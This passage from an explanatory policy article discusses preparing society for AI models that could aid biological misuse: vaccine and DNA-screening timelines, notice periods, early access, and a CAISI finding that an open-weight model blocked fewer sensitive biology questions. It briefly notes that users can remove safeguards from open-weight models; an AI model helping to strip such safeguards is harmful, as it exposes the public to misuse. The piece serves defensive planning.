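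A practical reason to begin with software is that a defender who uses a new model to find a flaw can often fix it within weeks. By contrast, finding a way to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't reveal how to protect people from it. The nearest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine, and the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than the current lead over open-weight models in hacking.

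Other preparations can begin sooner. Toner, who says she is not an expert in biosecurity, lists some examples:

- Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and the sequences they request.
- Governments can stockpile protective equipment and build up disease monitoring.
- Researchers can develop treatments and vaccines that work against many pathogens.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the broader case for this kind of work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that as the number of developers grows, it becomes less feasible to control which systems companies build and how those systems spread.

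Thirty days' notice would give a DNA company time to tighten its checks on risky orders, and a hospital time to count its masks and rehearse isolating patients, but it would be too short to build a monitoring network. Early access to the model itself would help fewer organisations than it does in cybersecurity. A DNA-screening company might use the model to look for dangerous sequences that its checks miss, but a hospital would have little use for it, and each extra account would add to the risk of misuse. Notices would also need care, because announcing that a particular model is good at designing pathogens could attract people who want to misuse it.

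Open-weight models make this harder too, because users can remove their safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, though that doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon. Toner thought the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests had given clear enough warning. Vaccines and monitoring take so long that governments would have to act on test results like these well before any particular model has a release date.
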